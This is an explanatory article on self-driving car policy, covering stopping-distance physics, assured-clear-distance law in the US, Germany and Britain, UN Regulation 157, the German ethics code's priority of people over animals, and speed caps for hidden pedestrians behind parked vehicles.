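# Stopping distance and harm to animals in self-driving car policy: how fast a car may drive, and whom it should protect first

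## What are the two rules, and how are they connected?

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed many rules for how such a car should behave, and two come up often. Under the stopping-within-sight rule, the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. Human drivers in many places have a similar legal duty, which United States law calls "assured clear distance ahead" (ACDA). Under the other rule, a car that can no longer avoid a collision should accept harm to animals to prevent harm to people.

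Both rules apply to a common street scene. A car travels at 50 km/h towards a van parked at the kerb. There may be a child, a dog or nobody behind the van, and the car's sensors cannot tell which. Engineers call this hidden area an occlusion. If a child runs out 15 m ahead, the outcome depends largely on how fast the car was going before the child came into view. If a dog runs out while a motorcyclist follows close behind, braking hard for the dog could injure the motorcyclist, so the car's designers have to decide which of the two matters more. The case with the child is common enough to be a standard test at Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) specifies a child dummy that runs into the car's path from behind an obstruction.

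### How the car perceives, predicts and plans

Engineers usually divide the driving task into perception, prediction and planning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which a perception module detects and classifies objects, marks out where the car can drive, and estimates the position and velocity of everything moving nearby. A prediction module forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. A planning module then chooses the car's path and speed.

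Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in American cities, sense their surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off objects, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, while radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo (2021) earlier gave the example of a deer dashing out of a bush to show where radar is useful. None of the three sensors gives a dependable view of a child standing behind a van. Without a measured position, the software cannot predict the child's path, so the designers have to assume a worst case, such as the fastest a child might run out.

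Newer systems separate the modules less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network combines the sensor data quickly and a slower one interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. In an interview in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained the need for the fast network with the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car: "Milliseconds really matter." The same article says that programmers of early systems decided by hand what to record about each object, whereas Waymo's networks now learn this from data.

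This affects how a company could build either rule into a car. Waymo runs a separate layer of software that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a layer could also enforce a top speed calculated from the clear distance. Putting people before animals is harder to add as a check, because the software must already have told them apart.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

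Stopping distance is the distance a car covers while the driver or system reacts, plus the distance it covers while braking. On a level road with steady braking, the formula is:

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second when the hazard comes into view, τ is the reaction time in seconds, and a is the deceleration from braking in metres per second squared. The first term is the reaction distance, which the car covers at speed v before the brakes act. The second term is the braking distance. A car of mass m has kinetic energy ½mv², and a braking force of ma removes ma of this energy per metre. Dividing the energy by the force cancels the mass and gives v²/(2a). Doubling the speed therefore doubles the reaction distance but quadruples the braking distance.

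At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, braking at 7 m/s² takes 13.8 m. A reaction time of 0.5 s adds 6.9 m, for a total of about 21 m. A reaction time of 1.5 s adds 20.8 m, for a total of about 35 m.

These inputs are realistic for a dry road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a friction coefficient of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt, which allows a deceleration of roughly 7 to 8 m/s², and human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 s. The British laboratory TRL puts the average reaction time at 1.5 s, according to *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, a statement from the road safety charity Brake. That is more than double the 0.67 s used for the stopping distances in Britain's Highway Code. Half a second is therefore quick for a person, and it is an assumption when applied to software, because the delay varies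 with the computing hardware and the algorithms.

Weather greatly affects stopping distance. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 s stops in about 26 m on dry asphalt and about 51 m on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

If the hazard is closer than the stopping distance, the car hits it at a speed that follows from the same quantities. Let D be the distance to the hazard when it comes into view. If D is greater than the reaction distance vτ, the impact speed is:

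v_impact = √(v² − 2a(D − vτ))

If D is no longer than the reaction distance, the car hits at its full speed v because the brakes have not begun to act. The table applies both formulas to a child who stops 15 m ahead of a car that brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.5 s reaction | Stopping distance, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed at 15 m, 0.5 s reaction | Impact speed at 15 m, 1.5 s reaction |
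|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 17 m | none | 21 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 14 m | 25 m | none | 40 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 35 m | 32 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 45 m | 49 km/h | 60 km/h |

With the faster reaction, a car travelling at 40 km/h stops about half a metre short of the child, but at 50 km/h it hits the child at 32 km/h. The extra 10 km/h makes such a large difference because a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres of braking. A faster reaction also helps, but it cannot prevent a collision at every speed, since at 60 km/h even a car with the faster reaction hits the child at nearly 50 km/h.

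The formula assumes that the car recognises a hazard as soon as it comes into view, but real perception is less reliable. Vassilev and colleagues tested five computer vision models on stop signs and found that fog and low sun degraded recognition most, and that recognition worsened with distance. Their test of adequate perception applies the logic of the stopping-within-sight rule by requiring the models to recognise the sign with enough confidence while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance. By that standard, a car in fog may have much less than 100 m of usable distance on a road with a clear 100 m line of sight.

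An experiment with the parked-vehicle scene suggests how much the approach matters compared with emergency braking. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian into computer reconstructions of real streets. The pedestrian came into view between 1.1 and 2.0 s before the collision would occur. Five rounds of extra training raised the collision-free rate of two publicly available driving models from 0.26 to 0.58 and from 0.39 to 0.77. Both models learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, but their braking after the pedestrian appeared stayed weak. In trials with a full-size car, the better model passed safely in four of five runs, compared with one of five before the training, but these are too few runs to prove much. The researchers had also trained the models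 on matching scenes with a parked vehicle and no pedestrian. When they left those scenes out, the collision-free rate rose to 0.94, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. These research models use only cameras, so the results are weak evidence about commercial driverless taxis. They do show that needless braking can prevent collisions in this scene, and that a test which counts only collisions would not detect it.

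### The German code of 2017

The best-known document to take up both ideas is a German ethics commission's code. Alexander Dobrindt, then the federal transport minister, appointed the commission in July 2016, and it presented its 20 rules in June 2017. Christoph Luetge, a professor of business ethics and one of the 14 members, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that he knew of few if any earlier cases in which a broad committee of independent experts had written an ethics code for automated driving ahead of regulation. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the heads of the country's main motoring club and its consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

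The code was nonbinding advice to the government, but the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement it, as Traffic Technology Today reported. The law firm Bird & Bird suggested in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* that courts might look to the rules when deciding liability. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving then made parts of the code binding, including, according to Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, the priority of human life and the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

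Rule 5 of *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), by the German transport ministry's (BMVI) Ethics Commission, is the code's closest match to the stopping-within-sight rule. Under rule 5, technology should be designed so that "critical situations do not arise in the first place", and vehicles should drive "in a defensive and anticipatory manner". The commission listed several means: restricting cars to traffic environments they can control, better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, and "intelligent" road infrastructure. It named no speed or distance, and it limited the duty to prevent accidents to what is "practically possible". The stopping-within-sight rule is therefore one way to carry out rule 5, but it is stricter than what the commission wrote.

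Rule 2 differs even more from the stopping-within-sight rule, because it compares automated cars with human drivers instead of setting a fixed standard. The state may license the cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Rule 3 adds that if the balance is positive, the cars may be introduced despite technologically unavoidable residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the precautions a design takes. Suppose a fleet of cars sometimes drives too fast to stop for a child behind a van, but injures half as many people per kilometre as human drivers do. The fleet satisfies rule 2 but breaks the stopping-within-sight rule. Whether it satisfies rule 5 depends on whether slowing down at every van was "practically possible", which the code does not specify.

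Rule 7 applies to hazards that prove unavoidable "despite all technological precautions being taken". Designers must then program the car, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. The rule lists animals and property together, but in its commentary the BMVI Ethics Commission reasoned that animals are sentient and that people owe them protection, though not the same status as humans. The commission therefore said that when no person is at risk of injury, protecting "highly developed" animals should come before preventing simple damage to property. It did not list the species it meant.

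The commission saw a difficulty with general rules of this kind, since damage to property can itself hurt people, for instance if a car hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill. It adopted rule 7 anyway because it judged that a simple rule that engineers can implement, and that works in most cases, is better than a full assessment of consequences, which no car could yet make. Animals raise the same difficulty. A collision with a moose can kill the people in the car, so a car that follows rule 7 has to compare the danger to people from hitting the animal with the danger from braking or swerving, rather than hit the animal by default.

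The commission treated conflicts between people differently. It used the term "dilemma situation" for a case in which the car must "decide" which of two evils to bring about. Under Rule 8, nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one human life and another in advance. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids setting victims off against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In an interview, TUM's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, Luetge gave the example of a child who appears on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop. A programmer may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as possible. A conflict between a person and an animal is thus one of the few that the commission was willing to settle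 in advance.

### Why the order matters

Under the opening words of rule 7, a designer first does everything practicable to keep the car out of emergencies, and the ranking of people above animals covers the emergencies that remain. In the street scene, a car that passes the van at 40 km/h and reacts in half a second can stop for anything that appears 15 m ahead, so it does not need to rank a child above a dog. People disagree about whether driving slowly enough eliminates such choices, since a worst-case assumption can be wrong and another vehicle can hit a car that has stopped in time.

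The stopping-within-sight rule is also easier for the software to apply. The formula doesn't depend on what the hazard is, so the car only needs to detect that something solid is in its path. To apply rule 7, it must tell a crouching child from a large dog within a fraction of a second, often in poor light. Mistaking a dog for a child means needless hard braking, and mistaking a child for a dog could kill the child. The stopping-within-sight rule also protects the dog, which gains nothing from rule 7 when a person is at risk.

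The ranking can still influence the car's speed well before any emergency. A designer might assume that on a forest road at night, a deer could step out but no pedestrian will. If harm to animals counts for little, the car may drive faster there than it would past a school, and it will hit more deer. Rule 7 does not address that choice of speed, because it applies only once a hazard has become unavoidable. Rule 5 covers speed on the approach, but it names "vulnerable road users" as the parties to protect, and that term ordinarily means people on foot or on two wheels.

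## Does the law already require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see?

The law in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Germany requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, at least for hazards they have reason to expect. Britain's Highway Code advises the same. However, courts usually excuse a driver who hits someone who enters the road without warning, and people commonly drive too fast on dark roads to meet this requirement. Most rules for automated driving instead use the standard of a careful and competent driver, but one United Nations regulation ties a car's top speed to the range of its sensors.

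### The clear distance rule in Ohio

The *Speed limits* section of the Ohio Revised Code contains the ACDA rule, which forbids driving too fast to stop "within the assured clear distance ahead". The same section permits 70 mph (113 km/h) on rural freeways, but drivers must go slower when they could not stop within the clear distance at that speed. Local authorities may raise some speed limits but may not change the ACDA rule. A charge under the rule need not state the driver's speed, presumably because the offence depends on speed relative to visibility.

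The Ohio Supreme Court's *Smiley v. Arrow Spring Bed Co* (1941) explains how to measure the distance. A man driving at night had hit an unlit truck parked on the road. He argued that a hill crest had hidden the truck and that an oncoming car's headlights had blinded him, but the court rejected both excuses. It defined the clear distance as extending to a discernible obstruction or, where darkness, a curve or a hill crest cuts off the view, as far as the driver can see. A driver must be able to stop within that distance at every moment and may not assume anything about the road beyond it.

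Ohio had adopted the rule only in 1929. A year earlier, the same court had held that a judge could not tell a jury that a driver was automatically negligent if he could not stop within the reach of his headlights. That left juries to decide each case on its facts, and the legislature changed the law to remove the uncertainty. Breaking the ACDA rule became negligence per se, meaning that proof of the violation is enough to prove negligence. The driver in *Smiley* therefore lost his whole claim, because at the time a person whose own negligence had contributed to a collision could recover nothing. Two of the seven justices dissented because they thought that a driver need not anticipate an illegally parked vehicle beyond a hill crest, and that a jury should have decided whether this driver had been careless.

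The rule applies only to objects a driver can make out. The Ohio Supreme Court quoted an Iowa decision under which a driver must be able to see a man, a horse, a cow or another vehicle in time to stop, but not necessarily a thin wire or a small stake. The rule treats a cow and a person alike because either one is an obstruction.

Ohio courts now apply a four-part test, set out in *Gardner v. XPO Logistics Freight, Inc* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024). A driver who hits an object has broken the rule if the object was ahead in the driver's path, was stationary or moving in the same direction, did not appear suddenly, and was reasonably discernible. In that case, a motorcyclist rode up the right side of a lorry making a wide right turn and hit its cab. He argued that the lorry had cut him off. The court disagreed, because the lorry's driver had signalled for 14 seconds before the collision and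 had never left the motorcyclist's line of travel.

### Sudden emergencies and hill crests

The third condition in the Ohio test reflects a broader principle, the sudden emergency doctrine, which generally excuses a driver who hits a person, vehicle or object that has moved unexpectedly into the car's path. *Vehicle automation and freeway 'pipeline' capacity* (Le Vine, Kong and colleagues, 2017) quotes a legal encyclopedia's example of a child who darts out from behind vehicles stopped in traffic. A driver who was keeping to a sensible speed and breaking no traffic rules is usually not legally responsible for hurting the child. According to the encyclopedia, a driver passing children playing on the grass beside a highway also has no duty to anticipate that they will drop from trees.

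Le Vine and colleagues cite a 1972 case, *Coppola v. Jameson*, for the principle that a hill crest, as a fixed feature of the road, does not create a sudden emergency. A driver approaching the crest can see that it hides the road beyond, and so has time to slow down.

Pennsylvania has the same statutory wording as Ohio, but its courts read it less strictly. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. List* (1995), a student came out of a series of bends at 40 to 45 mph and hit a garbage truck standing diagonally across the road. The jury found against her after the trial judge explained the ACDA rule but refused to explain the sudden emergency doctrine. The supreme court reversed the judgment. It pointed out that a driver at the top of a hill or in a sharp curve briefly has almost no guaranteed clear distance, so a literal reading would make any forward movement illegal. It held, quoting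 its own 1957 decision, that "Assured does not mean guaranteed." A driver must be able to stop for whatever may reasonably be expected in the road, which includes a stationary obstruction round a bend but not an oncoming car on the wrong side.

The court still treated clear violations severely. It distinguished an earlier case in which a driver had rounded a blind curve at 30 mph and met two trucks that had stopped for roadworks. She needed at least 77 feet (23 m) to stop and had about 30 feet (9 m) of clear road, so she had created the emergency herself. There was no comparable evidence that the student had been driving too fast, and the jury should have heard about both doctrines.

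The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's more recent *Graham v. Check* (2020) resembles the street scene with the parked van. A man in dark clothes was crossing a highway on a marked crosswalk before dawn, and a car waiting at the traffic light partly hid him from a driver approaching in the next lane. The light turned green and the driver accelerated past the waiting car. The driver said he first saw the pedestrian from 7 to 10 feet away, although the evidence suggested that an attentive driver could have seen him from 54 feet (16 m).

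The jury had found for the driver, but the court ordered a new trial because the judge should not have told the jury to consider the sudden emergency doctrine. Drivers have to expect pedestrians at a junction, and the court thought poor light and a blocked view called for more caution. It gave little weight to the driver's staying below the 45 mph limit. The court also advised judges to stop calling sudden emergency a "defense", since an emergency is only one of the circumstances a jury considers when deciding whether someone acted reasonably.

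In Ohio, the clear distance runs along the car's own path, so the ACDA rule does not cover a child who enters that path from behind the van. The driver must still travel at a speed that is reasonable for the conditions, but that is a matter of judgment. In Pennsylvania, a jury would have to consider whether a prudent driver would have expected a child there, which is more likely beside a school than on a rural highway. American courts therefore do not require a car to assume that a child may run out from behind every parked van, and a car that passes the van at 50 km/h may be driving lawfully even though it could not stop for the child.

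### Driving at night

Strict compliance is hardest on unlit roads. Le Vine and colleagues report that, according to a 1998 study by Leibowitz and colleagues, drivers could go no faster than about 20 mph (32 km/h) at night if they were to be sure of stopping for a pedestrian in dark clothes. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car stops from 20 mph in about 19 m, and from 55 mph in about 80 m. Posted limits on unlit roads are often far above 20 mph, and many drivers travel at or near them. Courts have nevertheless found drivers negligent for breaking the ACDA rule at night. Le Vine and colleagues cite *Mantz v. Continental Western Insurance Company* (1988) and *Dranzo v. Winterhalter* (1990).

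A driver can also win such a case. In *Christie v. McNeely* (2024), a car travelling at 55 to 60 mph in a 55 mph zone killed a man walking along an unlit country road. An engineer hired by the defence concluded that the driver first perceived the man from 121 to 141 feet away (37 to 43 m), which was consistent with an alert driver's performance, and could not have stopped in time. The Ohio Court of Appeals upheld a judgment for the driver that was granted without a trial. Its reasoning on negligence started from the driver's right of way, which meant he had no duty to look out for pedestrians who might violate it and had to take care only once he had discovered one.

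By the stopping formula, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 s could have stopped within 37 to 43 m on a dry road only if he was travelling at no more than about 32 to 36 mph. The engineer's finding that the driver could not stop is therefore also evidence that the driver was going too fast for the distance he could see. But the case is a weak precedent on that point, because the dead man's family had filed no expert report in time and the court relied on uncontradicted evidence. The distances also show that the limit of 20 mph would vary with the headlights, the pedestrian's clothing and how quickly the driver reacts.

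Drivers break the rule by day as well. *Bounds on Permissible Automated Vehicle Behavior on Virginia Freeways* (Goodall, 2020) reports an analysis of video from a California freeway that tested whether drivers had left enough room to stop. If drivers could react almost instantly and brake as hard as possible, they broke the rule only 0.2% of the time. With reaction times of 0.5 to 1.75 s, they broke it between 1.5% and 49% of the time. The estimated rate of compliance therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the driver.

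A manufacturer may find it harder than a human driver to defend the same behaviour. Le Vine and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's code leaves little doubt about why the car chose a speed or a gap, and that its stored sensor data make the facts of a crash harder to dispute. Courts make allowances for a person who has a split second to react, but a company that programs a car to drive at 55 mph on a dark road has made the choice in advance. The company is also a more attractive target for a lawsuit. However, Goodall notes that many American rules on following distance apply to the "driver" of a vehicle. If only a human can be a driver, those rules might not bind a self-driving car.

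### Germany and Britain

Germany sets out the duty more directly than the American states do. Section 3 of its road traffic regulations (*Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, or StVO) requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see, which Germans call driving on sight. On a road so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be in danger, drivers must be able to stop within half that distance, because the other vehicle needs room to stop too.

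Section 3 also sets a limit of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 m, and requires a lower speed if conditions make it necessary. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, for example, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react needs about 60 m to stop from 50 km/h, which is farther than the driver can see.

The German rule has an exception for motorways. Under section 18, drivers need not match their speed to the reach of their dipped headlights if, for example, the tail lights of the vehicle ahead are clearly visible and the gap to it is sufficient. Section 3 is stricter where children, older people and people in need of help are concerned, and requires drivers to exclude any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires self-driving cars to comply with the traffic rules for drivers,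 so these duties apply to them too.

In Britain, rule 126 of the Highway Code advises drivers to drive slowly enough to stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". This wording is at least as demanding as the German rule, since "well within" implies a margin, but it has less legal force. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, failing to follow the code is not in itself an offence, but either side in a court case may rely on the failure as evidence. A driver who hits a fallen tree round a bend has therefore not automatically broken the law, but will have difficulty explaining why the speed was reasonable.

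### Sensor range and top speed in UN Regulation 157

The first international rules for self-driving cars, UN Regulation 157, covered only motorway-type roads, which exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering. The United Nations at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h (*UN R157*, 2022, in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs) and entered into force on 4 January 2023 (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 01 series of amendments).

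To get approval for a higher speed, a manufacturer must declare a longer forward detection range, which is how far ahead the sensors can detect objects. The table lists some of the minimum ranges beside the distance a car needs to stop if it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s².

| Maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range | Stopping distance at 5 m/s², 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m |
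| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 91 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 128 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m |

From 80 km/h upwards, the two columns nearly match. The regulation therefore comes close to requiring that a car be able to stop within the distance it can see, assuming fairly firm braking. On a dry road there is some margin, because a car can brake at 7 m/s² or more. In bad weather that margin disappears. At 130 km/h on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the same car would need more than 280 m to stop. The drafters were aware of the problem. At a 2021 session, a British expert described work on strategies for adapting speed when braking performance or detection range is impaired, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

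The declared range also applies only to an open view, and a lorry ahead may block most of that view. Le Vine and colleagues distinguish two readings of the ACDA rule. On the weak reading, a car needs only to avoid the vehicle in front, which will itself take some distance to stop. On the strong reading, it must also be able to stop for a stationary object, such as a box on the road, that comes into view only after the vehicle in front has driven over it. According to figures from their study, reproduced by Goodall, the minimum time between the fronts of two cars at 65 mph is 1.8 s on the weak reading and 2.3 s on the strong one, even though the strong case assumes much harder braking. The choice of reading affects how many cars a motorway can carry.

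For other hazards, such as a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane, Regulation 157 instead requires that the system not cause a reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Under the regulation's guidance, what is preventable depends on how a competent and careful human driver would perform. One way to apply this test is to simulate an attentive driver, called a reference driver model, and use its response to a hazard as the standard for the car.

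### The careful and competent driver

Later rules for cars that drive themselves on ordinary streets rely mainly on this kind of test. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, requires them to drive at safe speeds, obey traffic rules and avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. It has no general formula that links speed to visible distance. Its suggested overall safety target is one death per ten million hours of operation, which a manufacturer could meet with cars that occasionally drive too fast to stop for a hidden child. In Germany, however, the traffic rules these vehicles must obey include the duty to drive on sight.

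The UN's planned global regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach. The responsible working party adopted a draft in January 2026 and put it forward for a vote in June. Under the draft, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than by meeting a maximum speed for each visibility distance.

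Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must be framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and so that roads will be safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport began gathering evidence for the principles in 2025. The act does not require a car to be able to stop within the distance it can see. The principles could include such a requirement, and rule 126 of the Highway Code would be a natural source for it.

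D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) defend a related standard for the United States in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They regard traffic law as a social contract in which each road user owes the others a duty of care. They argue that a self-driving car should first fulfil that duty, then actively avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code, and that courts should judge a programmer's interpretation of words such as "reasonable" by the same standard as a human driver's conduct. The model code on which American states base their traffic laws requires a speed that is reasonable and prudent in view of "actual and potential hazards". A van that may hide a child is surely a potential hazard, but an engineer cannot work out from that phrase how much the car should slow down.

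D'Amato and colleagues also want self-driving cars to obey every unambiguous provision of the traffic code, even those that human drivers routinely break. One of their reasons is that changing the law would then change how the cars drive. Their position would seem to require self-driving cars in Ohio to follow the assured clear distance ahead (ACDA) rule at night, and so to drive much slower than the surrounding traffic on unlit roads.

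A car can meet one of the two standards and fail the other on the same drive. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 55 mph on a dark road where it can detect a pedestrian from 60 m but needs 70 m to stop. It already violates a rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, even before anyone appears. If an attentive human driver would see the pedestrian only from 40 m, the car is still safer than that driver at the same speed, and it may pass a test that compares only their reactions. Whether it passes a test that also considers speed depends on how fast the model driver is going. The car does well if careful drivers are simply people who drive attentively at the usual speed. But if careful drivers follow the law as the Ohio Supreme Court stated it in 1941, they would have slowed down, and the car should have too.

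## How does a self-driving car calculate a speed from which it can stop?

A self-driving car can find the highest speed from which it can stop within the clear road ahead by solving the stopping distance formula for speed. If it reacts in half a second on a dry road, it can stop within 8 m from about 27 km/h and within 15 m from about 41 km/h. Where something blocks the car's view, its designers must also assume how fast a hidden person could step out. If they allow for a running child, a car passing close to a parked van has to slow almost to a standstill. Researchers have proved that cars following certain rules will avoid collisions, but each proof depends on assumptions about brakes, reaction times and other people's behaviour.

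### The speed cap

In the stopping distance formula, d = vτ + v²/(2a), a car at speed v with reaction time τ and deceleration a needs the distance d to stop. Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives a quadratic equation in v:

v² + 2aτv − 2ad = 0

Its positive root is the highest speed from which the car can stop within d:

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With 8 m of clear road, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², aτ is 3.5 m/s and the square root is √(12.25 + 112), or 11.15 m/s. The cap is the square root minus aτ, which is 7.65 m/s, or about 27 km/h. With 15 m of clear road, the square root is 14.91 m/s and the cap is 11.41 m/s, or about 41 km/h.

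Slightly exceeding the cap can cause a serious collision. If a person appears 8 m ahead and stays in the car's path, a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 4.2 m before it begins to brake, and hits the person at about 14 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car covers 5.6 m before braking and hits the person at about 34 km/h, which is 20 km/h faster.

The table gives the cap, rounded down, for several distances. The dry road allows braking at 7 m/s², and the wet road has a friction coefficient of 0.25.

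| Clear distance | Dry road, 0.5 s reaction | Dry road, 1.5 s reaction | Wet road, 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 27 km/h | 15 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h | 26 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 45 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 60 m | 92 km/h | 73 km/h | 57 km/h |

When a car has only 8 m to stop, a slow reaction lowers its speed cap more than a wet road does. At 30 m and beyond, the wet road lowers it more, because braking takes up a larger share of the stopping distance at higher speeds. A car therefore benefits most from faster computing in narrow streets and from good tyres on open roads.

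A reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s² are close to values other engineers use. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a model based on UN Regulation 157 in which the car reacts in 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s². Those values give almost the same speed caps, about 28 km/h for 8 m and 41 km/h for 15 m. The same work describes the regulation's model of a careful human driver, whose braking builds up to 7.59 m/s² over more than half a second. The formula ignores this build-up, which is roughly equivalent to another 0.3 s of reaction time.

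Designers may also want the car to stop a little short of the person. In the parked-vehicle experiment described earlier, Luo and colleagues trained their models on the driving of a rule-based program that reacted after 0.5 s, braked at up to 8 m/s² and was designed to stop 1 m from the pedestrian. In the 8 m example, a 1 m margin leaves 7 m for stopping and lowers the speed cap from about 27 to 25 km/h.

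### Planning for someone behind the van

On an open road, d is the distance the car can see to be clear. Beside a parked van, the car may have a view of 100 m of empty lane and still meet a child who steps into it 8 m ahead. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derived a speed cap for this case. The car repeats four steps as it moves:

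1. Find the edge of the hidden area. From the position and shape of the van, the software works out where a person could stand unseen, and which of those places is nearest to the car's path.
2. Assume that someone is standing there and is about to cross.
3. Bound how fast the person can emerge. Dividing the person's distance from the car's path by an assumed top speed gives t, the shortest time in which the person could get in front of the car.
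4. Cap the speed. If the front of the car will pass the crossing point in less than t, the person cannot get in front of it, and no cap applies. Otherwise the car must be able to stop before the crossing point, so the software uses the distance to that point as d in the formula.

These conditions imply a steady speed at which a car can pass the van. A car travelling at speed v covers its own stopping distance in τ + v/(2a) seconds if it does not brake. Suppose the hidden person needs at least that long to reach the car's path. If the person steps out while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance, the car can stop. If the person steps out later, the front of the car will have gone by before the person arrives. The highest steady speed is therefore:

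v = 2a(t − τ)

Suppose the brakes and reaction time are the same as before, and a hidden pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s. If the car leaves a gap of 1 m, t is 0.625 s and the car can pass at about 6 km/h. With a gap of 2 m, it can pass at about 38 km/h. If the pedestrian is instead a child running at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h), the speed for a 2 m gap falls to about 11 km/h.

Moving over can therefore help more than any likely improvement in the brakes. Graubohm and colleagues also treat sideways distance as the most important protection where something blocks the car's view, but oncoming traffic often leaves no room for it. The calculation also requires the car to keep going if the person steps out late, because braking then would give the person time to get in front of it.

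If the person can reach the car's path within the car's reaction time, no constant speed is low enough to guarantee that the car can stop in time. The speed cap therefore falls towards zero as the car approaches the edge of the van, and rises again only once the sensors can detect what is behind it.

### What the cap does to a car's speed

This happened when Graubohm and colleagues simulated a street with a 50 km/h limit and a large recreational vehicle parked 1 m from the car's path. They assumed a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s². Their software could recognise a new road user in 0.4 s or less, according to the figures they cite, but they allowed extra time for the brakes to respond and for the car to slow down as its speed cap fell.

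The pedestrian would need about 0.6 s to cover the metre, which is less than the car's reaction time. The car had to start slowing about 20 m before it drew level with the parked vehicle, and for a short stretch the speed cap was below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace. The cap lifted when sensors at the car's front corners could see past the parked vehicle. A car with sensors only on its roof would have had to slow more, because those sensors sit farther back and would see past the vehicle later.

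The researchers then simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where the car had to pass three recreational vehicles with 0.325 m to spare. They compared a setting that ignored occlusions, one that used the assumptions above, and one that combined a very slow reaction, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

| | No cap for occlusions | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
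| Lowest speed cap | none | 1.7 km/h | 0.02 km/h |
| Average speed while passing | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Time to drive the route | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car slowed nearly to a halt at each vehicle, and considerable risk remained. Children can run at twice the 5 km/h that the standard tests use, and they go even faster on bicycles or roller skates. On a winter road, a car may brake at less than 1 m/s². A child could also jump out of a parked car rather than from behind it.

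The cap covers only people who get in front of the car. Graubohm and colleagues point out that someone can also run into its side, even if the car has stopped. Lower speed may make such a collision less severe, but no speed can rule it out.

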